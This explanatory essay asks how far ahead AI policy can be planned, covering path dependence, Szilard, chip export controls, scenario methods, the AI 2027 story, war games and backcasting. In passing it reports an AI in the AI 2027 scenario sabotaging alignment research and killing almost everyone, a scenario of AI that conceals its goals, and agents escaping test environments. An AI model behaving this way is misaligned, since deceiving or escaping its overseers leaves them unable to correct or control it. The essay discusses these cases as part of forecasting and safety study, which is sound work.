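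In *Social Control of Technological Risks* (2016), Edward Parson, later one of the UCLA group that defined medium-term AI, compared the dilemma with about forty years of experience and found that governments had often escaped it. Some new machines do harm through familiar chemistry, so regulators can predict what a pollutant will do without fully understanding the engine that emits it. Nobody could accurately calculate the chance of a disaster with nuclear power stations or airliners, but there were few sites or standard designs to watch, and everyone wanted the operators to be careful, so several layers of safety were built in. Parson counts both as successes, though he admits that a few decades may be too short to judge rare catastrophes.

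Control was harder where the harm depended on how people responded to a technology, or where one name covered a loose collection of methods, as Parson said AI does. Legislators who tried to ban cloning had the second problem, and researchers worked around their clumsy definitions. Some aspects of AI are easier to foresee than others. Engineers can estimate how much electricity a data centre will need before it is built, but nobody can predict as reliably how teenagers will respond to an AI companion.

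### A sweet spot of 5 to 15 years

In the Trust & Technology Initiative essay, Whittlestone proposed escaping the dilemma by studying the effects that current research might have in 5 to 15 years. That range may be a "sweet spot", close enough to present trends for people to prepare, but far enough away that nobody has yet built a business or a habit around those effects.

A sweet spot exists only if people can foresee an effect before it becomes entrenched, and fast progress in AI makes this harder. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every 7 months, it grows about 380-fold in five years. If it doubles every 4 months, it grows about 33,000-fold. A forecast that has to allow for both rates can be based only loosely on present systems.

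People can also have less time to prepare than expected. One of the essay's examples was that language models might become a regular part of fake online personas and corrupt public debate. Counted from 2020, the 5-to-15-year range began in 2025, but OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, which let anyone use a fluent language model for free. The essay identified a real danger, but people had about two years to prepare for it instead of at least five.

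Many public decisions have not sped up to match. Suppose an agency decides in 2026 what to record about each benefit claim. In 2036 a far better AI may read those records, but it cannot recover facts that nobody wrote down. The agency can foresee this limit without knowing anything about the AI of 2036. AI could also make some old choices easier to undo, for instance by rewriting an office's ageing software in a week. The gap between how far ahead people can foresee and how long a decision lasts therefore varies a lot between decisions, and the fixed range of years is the weakest part of Whittlestone's claim.

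### Arthur's model of two technologies

A process is path dependent when its later outcomes depend on the order of early events. W. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) gives the classic economic explanation of how this can happen. IIASA, a research institute near Vienna, issued his first version, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, in 1983. According to IIASA, Arthur needed six years and 14 rewrites to get the paper published because it so strongly challenged the economics of the time.

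In the model, people arrive one at a time and make a permanent choice between technology A and technology B. Half prefer A and half prefer B. Each technology also becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. This might be because experience improves the technology, or because users benefit from using the same technology as others. The reference article *Path Dependence* gives the example of a railway, which gains from using the same track gauge as its neighbours.

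Suppose that someone who prefers technology A would get 10 points more from A than from B if nobody had adopted either, and that each earlier adopter adds one point to a technology's value. This person will choose A unless B leads by more than 10 adopters. People who prefer B behave in the same way towards A. More generally, if A is worth *a* and B is worth *b* to the person who prefers A when neither has any adopters, and each adopter adds *r*, that person switches to B when its lead exceeds (*a* − *b*)/*r*, which is 10 in this example.

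As long as neither technology leads by more than 10, each adoption is effectively a coin toss, because it depends only on which type of person arrives next. The lead therefore follows a random walk, rising or falling by one with each adoption. Once either technology leads by 11, everyone who arrives later chooses it, so its lead can only grow. Reaching that lead takes 11 × 11 = 121 adoptions on average. If A's current lead is *d*, counted as negative when B is ahead, A's chance of winning is (11 + *d*)/22.

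Now suppose that a government pays for five extra adoptions of A.

| Position before the government acts | A's chance of winning | A's chance after five extra adoptions |
|---|---|---|
| Level | 50% | 73% |
| B leads by 5 | 27% | 50% |
| B leads by 10 | 5% | 27% |
| B leads by 31 | 0% | 0% |

The same five adoptions add 23 percentage points in each of the first three cases, even when B has almost won. In this model, early help is no stronger than late help. Waiting is risky because the contest may end without warning. Half of these contests end within 91 adoptions, and only 37% are still open after 121.

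Once B leads by 31, the government would have to pay for 21 adoptions of A to reopen the contest, and A would then have a 5% chance of winning. To guarantee that A wins, it would have to pay for 42. This is why Arthur thought that small subsidies for an excluded technology achieve nothing, while large ones can drive out the leader.

An observer who knew everyone's preferences, but not the order in which people would choose, could predict that one technology would take over but not which one. This result depends on increasing returns, meaning that each technology becomes more attractive as more people use it. If both technologies instead became less attractive with use, as hydroelectric power does when the good dam sites run out and it gets more expensive, they would end up sharing the market roughly equally. They can also share it if the gains from experience run out early enough.

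Arthur's model leaves out two things that matter for AI. Nobody in it owns technology A or B, whereas an AI company can sell below cost to build a lead. Its adopters also ignore the future, though Arthur noted in the 1989 version that expectations can strengthen lock-in, since people may choose a technology because they think others will.

### The dispute over QWERTY

Arthur's best-known example is the typewriter keyboard. In 1873 Christopher Sholes arranged the letters so that the typing bars would come up from different directions and jam less often. Employers bought machines with this layout, typists learned it and teachers taught it, and it is still used long after the bars disappeared. Arthur called the layout "manifestly inefficient" for modern touch-typing and cited a report that the Dvorak keyboard, invented in 1932, was 35% faster.

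The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed the story in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), arguing that the evidence for Dvorak's superiority was poor and came partly from its inventor. In a 1956 test for the US government, typists who retrained on Dvorak needed more than 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed. With further training, they improved more slowly than typists who had stayed with QWERTY.

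Both sides can accept that QWERTY lasted because so many people already used it. They disagree about whether this left people much worse off, and the answer determines whether 1873 was an intervention point. If the two keyboards are about equally good, and a campaigner had persuaded Sholes to choose another layout, the effect would have lasted 150 years but hardly mattered. Similarly, nobody seems to be worse off because clock hands turn clockwise. According to Arthur, some early clocks ran anticlockwise, including one of 1433 in Florence cathedral, but the anticlockwise convention died out after about 1550.

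Harmful lock-in is harder to prove because nobody can see how the losing technology would have developed. Arthur thought steam cars might have done as well as petrol cars with the same amount of engineering, which is possible but cannot be tested now. IIASA's account of his work describes VHS videotape as beating a technically better rival, Beta, but early VHS tapes could record for longer, and many buyers wanted that. Economists also picked these cases because they were striking, so the examples are weak evidence of how often lock-in happens. The evidence that early choices persist is considerably stronger than the evidence that they often leave people stuck with something much worse.

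How long a lock-in lasts depends on what carries over to the next technology. VHS disappeared when discs replaced tape, but QWERTY moved from typewriters to computers and phones because people were already trained to use it. An AI company's lead in chatbots might disappear when a new technology replaces them, as VHS did. The permissions that people grant to AI agents, or the habits that children form with them, might carry over to the next technology, as QWERTY did.

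Cheap AI labour could make it easier to convert files and code, but everyone would still need to switch together. Sweden's move from driving on the left to driving on the right in September 1967 worked because all drivers switched on the same morning.

### Recognising a critical juncture

Political scientists use path dependence to explain institutions. In *The Study of Critical Junctures*, Capoccia and Kelemen describe long periods of stability occasionally interrupted by brief phases of flux, called critical junctures. Choices made during these phases close off alternatives and set up institutions that then reinforce themselves. In *Critical junctures* (2016), Capoccia defines them as situations of uncertainty in which the decisions of important actors are causally decisive for the path an institution takes.

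People can check part of this definition at the time. A minister will usually know whether several options are open and whether a vote is due, but can't yet know that the vote will be decisive, because that depends on what happens over the following decades. The label can be unclear even in hindsight. According to *The Logic of Critical Event Analysis*, it is hard to know exactly what researchers mean when they call an event a critical juncture for some outcome. The paper's own test is that the event was contingent, meaning it might not have happened, and causally important for the outcome.

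In Arthur's model, an observer who knows that people switch at a lead of 11 can see that a contest with a lead of 4 is still open. Nobody knows the equivalent number for an AI regulator or a treaty. The best available signs that a decision will last are probably the things that would make it harder to reverse next year, such as signed contracts, trained staff and companies that would lose money from a change.

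Some periods of flux are scheduled, which makes them much easier to prepare for. China will probably adopt the first five-year plan of its next long stage of modernisation around March 2036. Anyone who wants that plan to treat AI differently knows roughly when a proposal must be ready, even without knowing what AI will be able to do by then. A crisis may open up more options than a scheduled review, but nobody can know its date in advance.

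### Evidence that foresight has paid off

Leo Szilard is the usual example of someone who saw a technological danger years ahead and acted on it. He thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and for more than five years nobody else concentrated on the problem, according to the historian of physics Spencer Weart. AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016) describes how he patented the idea in 1934 and tried to get the British government to keep it secret. The War Office refused, but the Admiralty accepted the patent in 1936, after he warned that the process could contribute to bombs thousands of times more powerful than ordinary ones.

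Katja Grace, who runs AI Impacts, studied Szilard's case for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Her conclusions in *New report* (2015) are less flattering than the legend. It is unclear whether Szilard meant his patent to hide the idea or to interest the military, and it did neither.

Szilard's best chance to keep chain reactions secret came in early 1939, after German scientists had discovered fission. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) recounts that he wanted to ask Enrico Fermi and Frédéric Joliot-Curie to keep quiet about them but was delayed by a bad cold. Within about a week, Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer had each thought of chain reactions themselves. Szilard did persuade many physicists to hold back sensitive results, but Joliot-Curie's team published in March and April, and on 29 April German officials held a secret meeting on fission.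 Grace concludes that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project, but that this may not have mattered much, since the project fell far behind for other reasons.

The letter that Szilard and Albert Einstein sent to President Roosevelt in August 1939 also achieved less than people often think. Ord describes the American programme as stuck in a badly run committee for the following three years. It began to make progress after Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist, flew in from Britain to ask why nobody had responded to a British report, and found that the head of the programme had filed it away. The United States spent about $15 million in the first three years and $1.8 billion in the next three.

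Szilard's forecast was excellent, but for most of the 1930s he could do almost nothing useful with it. His real opportunity to act lasted a few months. Starting early probably helped mainly by making him an expert on the problem before anyone else knew it existed.

In 1975, scientists met at the Asilomar conference in California to agree on safety rules for recombinant DNA, the new technique of joining DNA from different organisms. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) found that all researchers had obeyed a voluntary pause on some experiments before the meeting. The US National Institutes of Health then made the resulting guidelines a condition of funding, and companies followed them voluntarily. The guidelines still existed forty years later, though in a much looser form.

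But the scientists at Asilomar were worried about experiments they could already do, and were not planning forty years ahead. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, recalled that they spent little time on dangers five or more years away. The dangers they feared turned out to be almost non-existent, though the conference did improve laboratory safety in general and may have helped scientists to avoid government regulation. Asilomar shows that a decision can last for decades without anyone intending it to, so it is weak evidence for long-range planning.

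AI Impacts later looked for better examples in its *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020). It sought efforts to address severe, complex problems decades ahead, without broad scientific concern, experience of similar problems or feedback on progress. Rick Korzekwa spent about half an hour on each of 20 leads and scored them out of 10, giving about two-thirds of the weight to how early people had acted and how little feedback they had. Korzekwa found no clear example, though six leads seemed worth a closer look. The average score was 5.6, compared with 7.24 for Szilard and 5.70 for Asilomar.

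The highest-scoring lead, at 7.11, was Alexander Fleming's 1945 warning that careless use of penicillin could make microbes resistant to it. AI Impacts dates the first documented resistance to more than 20 years later, but a London hospital was reporting many resistant infections by 1947, so Fleming's warning was correct but came only shortly before the problem.

A search of 10 to 20 hours is too short to show whether early action usually fails or people rarely try it. Successful prevention is also easy to miss because the disaster never happens. The survey's finding about feedback is more useful. Even the Swiss, who prepared a mountain redoubt against an invasion that never came, could learn from other countries' wars. Korzekwa suggests that feedback may be common enough that we will get it with AI too, or that AI may be a rare exception. Developers already get some feedback about weak controls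 when agents escape from test environments, though perhaps not about how a much more capable system would behave.

Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* lists only six cases that resemble AI development, including the physicists of 1939 and Asilomar. Self-governance efforts seem more likely when the field is small, the risk is salient, the government looks ready to step in, and gatekeepers such as journals support them. AI's risks are now salient and governments are threatening to act, but the field is far too large for one person to write to everybody who matters.

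### Which AI decisions might qualify

The table applies the three conditions to four kinds of decision. The entries are rough judgments, and particular cases will differ.

| Decision | Would the effect persist into 2036–2046? | Who can reach it now? | Is the direction of the effect known? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding an AI institution | Often, though its purpose may change | Member governments, mainly at the start | Partly, because later members can redirect it |
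| Building chip factories | Probably, through sites, suppliers and skills | A few governments and companies | Poorly, because more chips help every kind of user |
| Setting a legal precedent | Usually, unless a legislature overrides it | Courts and the parties to a suitable case | Fairly well for the parties, less well for society |
| Agreeing on a technical standard | Potentially for decades, if later systems depend on it | A small group of engineers and companies | Often only for its first uses |

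Institutions are easiest to influence when they are new, but that influence may not last. The Global Partnership on AI kept its name only by merging with an older organisation, and its original mission did not survive. Asilomar's guidelines lasted better, perhaps because a funding agency adopted them and scientists needed its money. A founder who wants an AI body to matter in 2040 should probably care less about its statement of principles than about who will pay for it and what people would lose by ignoring it.

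Courts can only decide the cases that come to them. Suppose an AI agent signs a ruinous contract in 2027, and a court holds that the company using the agent must pay. Insurers, software firms and later judges would build on that ruling. By 2037, a legislature that wanted to make the developer pay instead would face an insurance industry that had priced its policies on the assumption that the user pays. But the people who would benefit from a different ruling may not know about the case while it is being decided. Parson's warning about loose definitions also applies, since a 2027 ruling about "AI" may fit the systems of 2037 badly.

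Technical standards come closest to Arthur's model, because each new user makes a standard more valuable to the next. In 1981 engineers published a version of the internet's basic protocol with room for about 4.3 billion addresses. They specified a replacement with far more room in the 1990s, yet networks worldwide still use the old version. A standard for how AI agents identify themselves could last as long, and a few companies could settle it within months. Its effects are harder to predict. If every agent carried its owner's name, courts could trace harm back to the owner, but a government could also use the name to track a dissident.

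### Chip export controls

A forecaster can be right about an event and wrong about whether it is good. The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius foresaw that burning fossil fuels would warm the planet but expected the warming to benefit people, as *How effectively can we plan for future decades?* notes. Arrhenius did not urge anyone to burn more, but people who burned fuel faster to bring about those benefits would have done harm.

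The American controls on selling advanced AI chips to China may have a similar problem. They clearly matter, and the US government clearly had the power to impose them, as it did in October 2022. But in the Forethought essay, Ord suggests that by 2035 the controls "may well have backfired", because they give Chinese companies a reason to build their own chip industry, and by then those companies will have had 13 years to get good at it. Ord says the White House considered this when it drafted the controls but was focused on shorter timelines.

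Suppose, using invented numbers, that the controls immediately halved China's supply of AI chips but raised its annual growth from 40% to 50%. China would have fewer chips than without the controls for about ten years, until 2032, and more after that. If the controls raised growth only to 45%, China would have fewer chips for almost 20 years, until 2042. That difference of five percentage points, which nobody could have measured in 2022, determines whether the policy leaves China with more or fewer chips in 2036, when the ten-to-twenty-year window opens.

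Ord offers the backfire as a possibility and gives no data for it. China had made self-sufficiency in chips a national aim before 2022, so some of the growth would have happened anyway. The United States and its allies also restrict the machines that make advanced chips, which should slow the industry that the chip controls encourage. The argument still shows why this decision is hard to judge. Two officials could both want China to have fewer chips when transformative AI arrives, and both accept the first set of invented numbers, but disagree about the policy because one expects that AI in 2029 and the other in 2039.

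## Exploring possible futures with scenarios, games and expert panels

If one official expects transformative AI in 2029 and another expects it in 2039, they may never agree on a date, but they could still write out both futures and look for the decisions that would matter in each. Researchers have several methods for doing this without settling on a single forecast. These methods suit deep uncertainty, in which people do not know or cannot agree on the probabilities, on what causes what, or on which outcomes they want. Parson and colleagues think such methods can encourage a useful mix of imagination and discipline, but warn that the methods "do not surmount deep uncertainties".

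### Scenario planning

Herman Kahn pioneered scenario analysis at RAND, an American research institute, in the 1960s. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) traces the method's popularity in business to Shell, which used scenarios to handle the 1973 oil crisis much better than its competitors did.

Planners begin by identifying drivers, the forces that could change whatever they are studying. Some drivers, such as the number of future pensioners, are fairly predictable and belong in every scenario. Others, called critical uncertainties, matter a lot but are hard to predict. Planners combine different outcomes of these uncertainties into a few contrasting futures, write each one up as a story, and ask how a proposed policy would fare in it.

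In 2023, the British Government Office for Science developed scenarios for AI with the help of more than 70 experts. It chose five critical uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who owns it and can use it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how countries behave towards one another. For each, it described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030, which gave 32 combinations. Staff checked every outcome against every other and threw out the combinations that made no sense. That left 13, from which the experts chose the five they thought most varied and informative. The office published these scenarios in April 2025 in its *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*.

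By June 2026 AI had changed so much that GO-Science rewrote all the stories. It kept the critical uncertainties almost as they were, except that it separated job losses from how widely people use AI. Because the list of uncertainties needed much less revision than the stories, it may be more useful to anyone looking ten or twenty years ahead.

| Scenario for 2030 | What AI can do | What else happens |
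|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks | People restrict its use, few lose their jobs, and security measures contain most harms |
| Open Frontier | Outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Models that anyone can download nearly match the best, and many harms get past security measures |
| Augmented Growth | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | People stay involved in most tasks, new jobs appear, and the economy booms |
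| Transformation Economy | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | People drop out of most tasks, many lose their jobs, and most of the profits go abroad |
| Take-Off | Outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Countries race, neglect safety, and deploy AI that conceals its goals |

The scenarios that share a level of capability are the most useful for finding branching points. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy contain roughly equally capable AI, but in Augmented Growth, social, legal and practical constraints keep people involved in most tasks. This suggests that liability law and public procurement rules could be intervention points even if nobody can influence how fast AI improves. However, the difference between the two futures is an assumption, so comparing them provides no evidence that a liability law would keep people involved.

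GO-Science left British government action out of the scenarios so that departments could test their own policies against them. It also generally assumed that more capable AI would be used more widely, though it acknowledged that regulation, cost or public distrust could prevent this. It gave no likelihoods, which is honest, but a hurried reader might assume that each of the five scenarios has a 20% chance. The new edition scores six uncertainties from 1 to 5, which allows 15,625 combinations, and the scenarios describe five of them.

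Few official scenarios reach 2036. The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) uses expert opinion and indicators of AI capability to describe four possible paths, from stalled to accelerated progress. The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) crosses advances in AI with workforce trends, and also stops at 2030. GO-Science does extend each of its scenarios to 2040 with a short outlook. Under Slow Burn, for example, it suggests that a sudden breakthrough after a slowdown could catch institutions off guard, and that China might overtake the United States. These outlooks raise good questions about the ten-to-twenty-year window, but a few paragraphs don't give enough detail to test a policy against.

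### One detailed story: AI 2027

The AI Futures Project took almost the opposite approach in AI 2027, published in April 2025. It wrote a single, very detailed story that splits once, near the end. AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview on a podcast about AI safety research, describes how the team worked. They first estimated how much computing power AI companies would have. For the big questions, such as when AI would automate research and how governments would react, they tried to choose the answers they thought most likely. They then filled in the details a story needs, knowing that many were improbable.

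The story begins in mid-2025. By early 2026, software progress at the leading company, OpenBrain, is 1.5 times as fast as it would be without AI. In 2027 its AI comes close to taking over all coding, and China steals the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI. Over about a year, AI that improves itself advances from automated coding to superintelligence. Staff see signs that it is sabotaging alignment research, which aims to keep an AI's goals in line with human ones. Someone leaks the warnings, and a committee of officials and company staff votes on whether to slow down. If the committee votes to keep racing, AI controls nearly everything by 2030 and kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. If it votes to slow down, the company switches to a safer design, which works.

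Lifland says the team tried to write a better version of the good ending, in which people would be safe even if alignment took longer than two or three months. They could not find one that seemed realistic, because China was only months behind, which left no time to wait. In the published version, humanity is partly just lucky. This failure may be the most useful result of the exercise. The theft has already removed the option of a long pause by the time the committee votes. At least in this story, OpenBrain's security a year or two earlier would be a better place to intervene than the vote, even though the vote looks like the main branching point.

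Each added detail makes a story less likely to be right. If a story makes ten independent claims and each has an 80% chance of being right, the whole story has an 11% chance. Lifland thought the particular goals that the team gave its AI had perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being right. He also points out that a writer who always chooses the most likely next step will leave out unlikely events. If an extraordinary event has a 3% chance of happening each month, it has a 97% chance of happening at least once in ten years, but a story written this way up to 2046 would never include it and would have far too few such events overall.

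The choice of year caused more trouble than any other detail. When the team started writing in early 2024, 2027 was Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AGI. By publication it had moved to 2028, and Lifland's was 2031, according to the AI Futures Project. The team kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought it the single most likely year, which often comes before the median in forecasts with a long tail of later dates. Another reason was that the date would be "annoying to change", as Scott Alexander, who rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging, admits in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. He suggests thinking of the scenario as an 80th-percentile fast one, meaning that events would move more slowly in about four futures out of five.

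Many readers took the scenario *AI 2027* for a prediction. When the AI Futures Project published later dates, *The Guardian* reported that a leading expert had delayed his timeline for AI's possible destruction of humanity, and *Inc.* said that he had predicted the end of humanity in 2027. The Project replied that it had never been confident of any year and that several newspapers had compared the year it had once thought most likely with its new median estimates. It has since added a paragraph about this to the scenario's foreword. The newspapers got the statistics wrong, but the year in the title made the mistake easy. A reader who remembers only the title will also consider the whole scenario refuted once 2027 has passed, including the parts about theft and racing that do not depend on the date.

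Because the scenario is so detailed, people can check its predictions. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that progress on measurable quantities was about 65% of the predicted pace. FutureSearch, a forecasting group that had expected research bottlenecks, commercial incentives and government intervention to delay such AI, found the scenario far-fetched at first. A year later, one of its forecasters wrote that many specific predictions seemed "scarily close" to reality. The opening chapters therefore have a good record, but that is little evidence of whether the committee's vote would decide anything.

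### Role-play and simulation games

A single writer is hard to surprise because they decide what every character does, whereas players in a role-play game have to respond to other people's decisions. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) describes more than 30 sessions in which people played presidents, generals, company heads and campaigners.

Each turn of the game stands for one or two years. The players negotiate, then choose actions, some secret and some public. A facilitator decides what happens, sometimes using random numbers, and announces the new state of the world. After four to eight turns, or 4 to 16 simulated years, the facilitator reveals the secrets and everyone discusses what surprised them. To avoid dull games, the designers suggest that about one action in ten should be one the player thinks has only a 10% chance of being taken in reality.

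Some games started as late as 2028, and a 16-year game starting then would end in 2044, well inside the ten-to-twenty-year window. In one three-player game, unemployment in 2035 was 17.1%, but a basic income kept most people content. Sources had told the press that someone had built AGI, and their confidence that it was safe ranged from 25% to 75%.

The designers turned these sessions into a more structured game called Intelligence Rising. Two teams play the American and Chinese governments and two play technology companies. Each team gets only two policy actions per turn, so it has to decide what to neglect, and it divides its researchers among technologies that unlock one another. Gruetzemacher and colleagues drew on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totalling almost 200 hours. Three facilitators listed their observations separately and then sorted them into 12 recurring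 patterns.

Companies usually raced one another and often neglected safety while telling governments it was important. Spying was common, and the losing side often attacked to stop the other from deploying its most advanced AI. Governments mostly reacted to problems that had already appeared. A score for global stability typically started at 7 out of 10 and fell to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. Only a few games produced an agreement to slow AI down or build it jointly, and players often broke it. Most players showed no awareness of path dependence when they set policy.

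The facilitators gave almost every team that was about to deploy the most advanced AI an explicit chance to wait for safety reasons. No team took it, although many of the players knew the risks well. Players sometimes agreed to pause earlier, before anyone had reached that level, and those pauses often prevented disaster. This fits the difficulty Lifland's team had with its ending. By the last and most dramatic decision before deployment, the players have too much to lose by waiting.

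The 43 games are weaker evidence than they might seem. The same three people designed the game, ran it, interpreted the results and wrote the paper, and they had documentation forms for only 17 of the games. Most players were young, well-educated Europeans and North Americans, and some sessions took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to worry about AI already. Some of the patterns also come from the rules. Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed the game so that companies would get ahead of governments that did not act early, and then observed that governments usually fell behind. The players' refusal to wait is more interesting because the rules left them free to choose. Even so, real chief executives might choose differently, because they could lose their company or go to prison.

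### Delphi panels

People who meet face to face may defer to whoever is most senior or talks most. Researchers at RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to avoid this. An organiser sends the same questions to every member of a panel, and they answer privately and give their reasons. The organiser then sends the panel the median answer, the spread of answers, and the arguments of those who disagreed, without names, and asks everyone to answer again. The rounds continue until the answers stop changing much.

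Suppose nine experts estimate when AI will decide most disability claims without a person. The median is 2038, but one expert says 2029 because a government has already drafted a contract for such a system. In the second round, the others read this reason without knowing who gave it. Some bring their dates forward, while others reply that the courts would block the contract. A court case, which nobody mentioned in the first round, is now a possible branching point. In 1970 Murray Turoff proposed a variant called the policy Delphi, which is designed to bring out such disagreements rather than reach consensus.

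Ross Gruetzemacher, who also helped run Intelligence Rising, led a 2021 Delphi study that surveyed experts on which questions and methods for forecasting AI deserved priority. It produced a research agenda rather than a forecast of AI. The experts considered statistical methods more promising but wanted other techniques used alongside them. They also gave high priority to finding ways to check forecasts before their target dates.

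The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament resembled a Delphi in some ways. Participants gave written reasons for their forecasts, though they also argued in teams. The results show that exchanging reasons may do little to resolve disagreement on long-range questions. At the end of the tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

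When Delphi panels converge, members may have learned something or simply moved towards the median. In a 1999 review of experiments, Gene Rowe and George Wright found that Delphi panels were more accurate than a simple average of separate opinions in 12 studies, less accurate in two and about equal in two. Many of these experiments used questions whose answers the researchers could look up, so they are weak evidence of how well panels can forecast 2040. Choosing a panel is also difficult because, according to the Trust & Technology Initiative, existing methods tend to favour either deep expertise or wide participation. Engineers, for example, may know what AI could do to a benefits system but not what happens to a family whose claim is wrongly rejected.

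### Backcasting from 2040

Backcasting starts from a future that people want, whereas the methods described so far start from the present. John Robinson named it in 1982 in work on energy policy. Participants describe the future they want and give it a date. They then work backwards, asking at each step what would have to be in place just before, until they reach something that somebody could do now.

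AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is the closest thing to a backcast of the ten-to-twenty-year window, though it presents itself as a recommendation and runs forwards, year by year. In its scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, which would otherwise arrive in 2030, until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would spread its development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

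The scenario's logic is clearer in reverse, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* gives most of the steps. By about 2040, people trust AI enough to give it the final say over such things as nuclear weapons. That trust requires years of alignment research first, done largely by AI at the level of top human geniuses inside guarded data centres. The research requires a pause in AI development at that level in the mid-2030s. Neither the United States nor China will pause unless it can check that the other has too, so each must know where the other's AI chips are and what they are being used for. This requires monitoring equipment that does not yet exist and would take one to two years to get ready. Somebody can therefore decide now whether to pay for the equipment.

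Working backwards also produces deadlines. The two countries could track down an estimated 98.5% of existing chips. On the same estimates, a secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a dangerous lead, so the pause cannot go on indefinitely. Agreements also break down. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran held for barely two years.

The plan depends on American leaders making only good decisions, an assumption made for the sake of the story, although other countries are meant to behave realistically. One reader commented that the plan also assumes American leaders will see AI and rivalry with China as a single problem by 2028, and wondered why the government does not simply take over the AI companies. A backcast can show that one route to a wanted future needs certain steps, but other routes may not need them. People also want different futures. Somebody who does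 not want AI to control nuclear weapons in 2040 has no reason to accept the earlier steps merely because they lead there.

### Actors and their decisions

Parson and colleagues propose studying decisions more than algorithms, with a more modest starting point. For each decision, a researcher lists the people and organisations involved, what they want, what resources they have, and how their choices depend on one another.

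Suppose a national benefits agency has to decide this winter whether to buy AI that drafts decisions on disability claims, under a contract that runs through 2036.

| Actor | What they want | What they can do | What limits them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minister | Savings before the next election | Approve or refuse the contract | The finance ministry and the press |
| Agency managers | Fewer overdue claims | Write the terms and decide how many caseworkers to keep | Budgets and staff shortages |
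| Supplier | A long contract that is costly to leave | Bid low now and charge more later | Rival suppliers, until the agency signs |
| Caseworkers | Their jobs and some discretion | Strike, or ignore the drafts | Targets and the risk of dismissal |
| Claimants | Correct decisions and a fair appeal | Go to court | Money and access to records |

Losing experienced caseworkers matters far more here than which AI the agency uses. The supplier will probably replace the model many times before 2036, but caseworkers who leave in 2028 will not come back. The minister gains from their departure before the election, while the harm arrives years later, when the agency can no longer do the work itself and the supplier knows it. The researcher might therefore propose that the contract let the agency take all its records elsewhere and require it to keep enough trained staff to handle claims for several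 months without the system. The finance ministry is the obvious ally, since it will still be paying in 2036. The ministry has to act before the agency signs, because afterwards the supplier has no reason to agree.

This analysis needs no forecast of when human-level AI will arrive, although very capable AI might make the staff reserve pointless. The researcher explores other futures by changing one row at a time, for instance by supposing that the supplier goes bankrupt or that claimants win a large case.

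The method works less well for effects that nobody chooses. If thirty countries bought from the same supplier, one company's software might define disability for much of the world without any minister deciding that it should. Parson and colleagues make such outcomes central to their account of the medium term, and they do tell researchers to look at how decisions interact. But a list of the actors involved in one country's contract would probably leave out the other 29 countries.

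### Do these methods improve judgment?

Good stories can make judgment worse. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked 115 people at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts, about possible events in the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would break off relations. The second outcome cannot be more likely than the first, because it includes the first. Yet the average estimate was 0.47% for the invasion and break together and 0.14% for the break alone. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made it easier to imagine.

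Details in AI 2027 such as the stolen model and the leaked memo may make a reader less doubtful that superintelligence could arrive within three years, although each detail makes the story as a whole less likely. Lifland hoped that a scenario would feel more real to people than an abstract argument. A scenario that feels real helps persuade people to take a neglected danger seriously, but how real it feels is a poor guide to the danger's probability.

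Writing several scenarios does not fully solve the problem. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock reported experiments in which specialists worked through many possible futures for a country and found more and more of them plausible, until their probabilities added up to more than 100%. Open-minded experts, who were usually the better forecasters, were especially prone to this. The obvious remedy is to rescale the probabilities afterwards so that they add up to 100%. However, Paul Schoemaker found in the early 1990s that business students who worked through contrasting scenarios generally gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities, which helps people who start out overconfident.

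The evidence for role-play is better, at least for conflicts. Avin and colleagues cite work by Kesten Green, J. Scott Armstrong and Andreas Graefe on predicting what the parties to a dispute will do. In a 2011 study of nine real conflicts, Green and Armstrong asked people to imagine themselves in each party's position. Experts chose the actual decision 31% of the time and novices 33%, close to the 28% expected from guessing. When groups of novices acted out the roles and negotiated with one another, their decisions matched the real ones 60% of the time. But those participants had a description of an existing dispute and a short list of possible outcomes. Players of Intelligence Rising also have to invent the dispute, after several turns of imagined events.

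To test whether scenarios help people plan twenty years ahead, researchers would have to spend twenty years comparing similar organisations that did and did not use them. Shell's success with scenarios in 1973 cannot replace that comparison, because people remember it for having gone well.

### Testing a possible intervention point

These methods can show that a decision is open to somebody and that a believable chain of events leads from it to a different future, but not how likely that chain is, how long the effect would last, or whether the result would be good. The present decision behind the plan for 2040, which concerns equipment for monitoring data centres, illustrates both the strengths and the limits of these methods.

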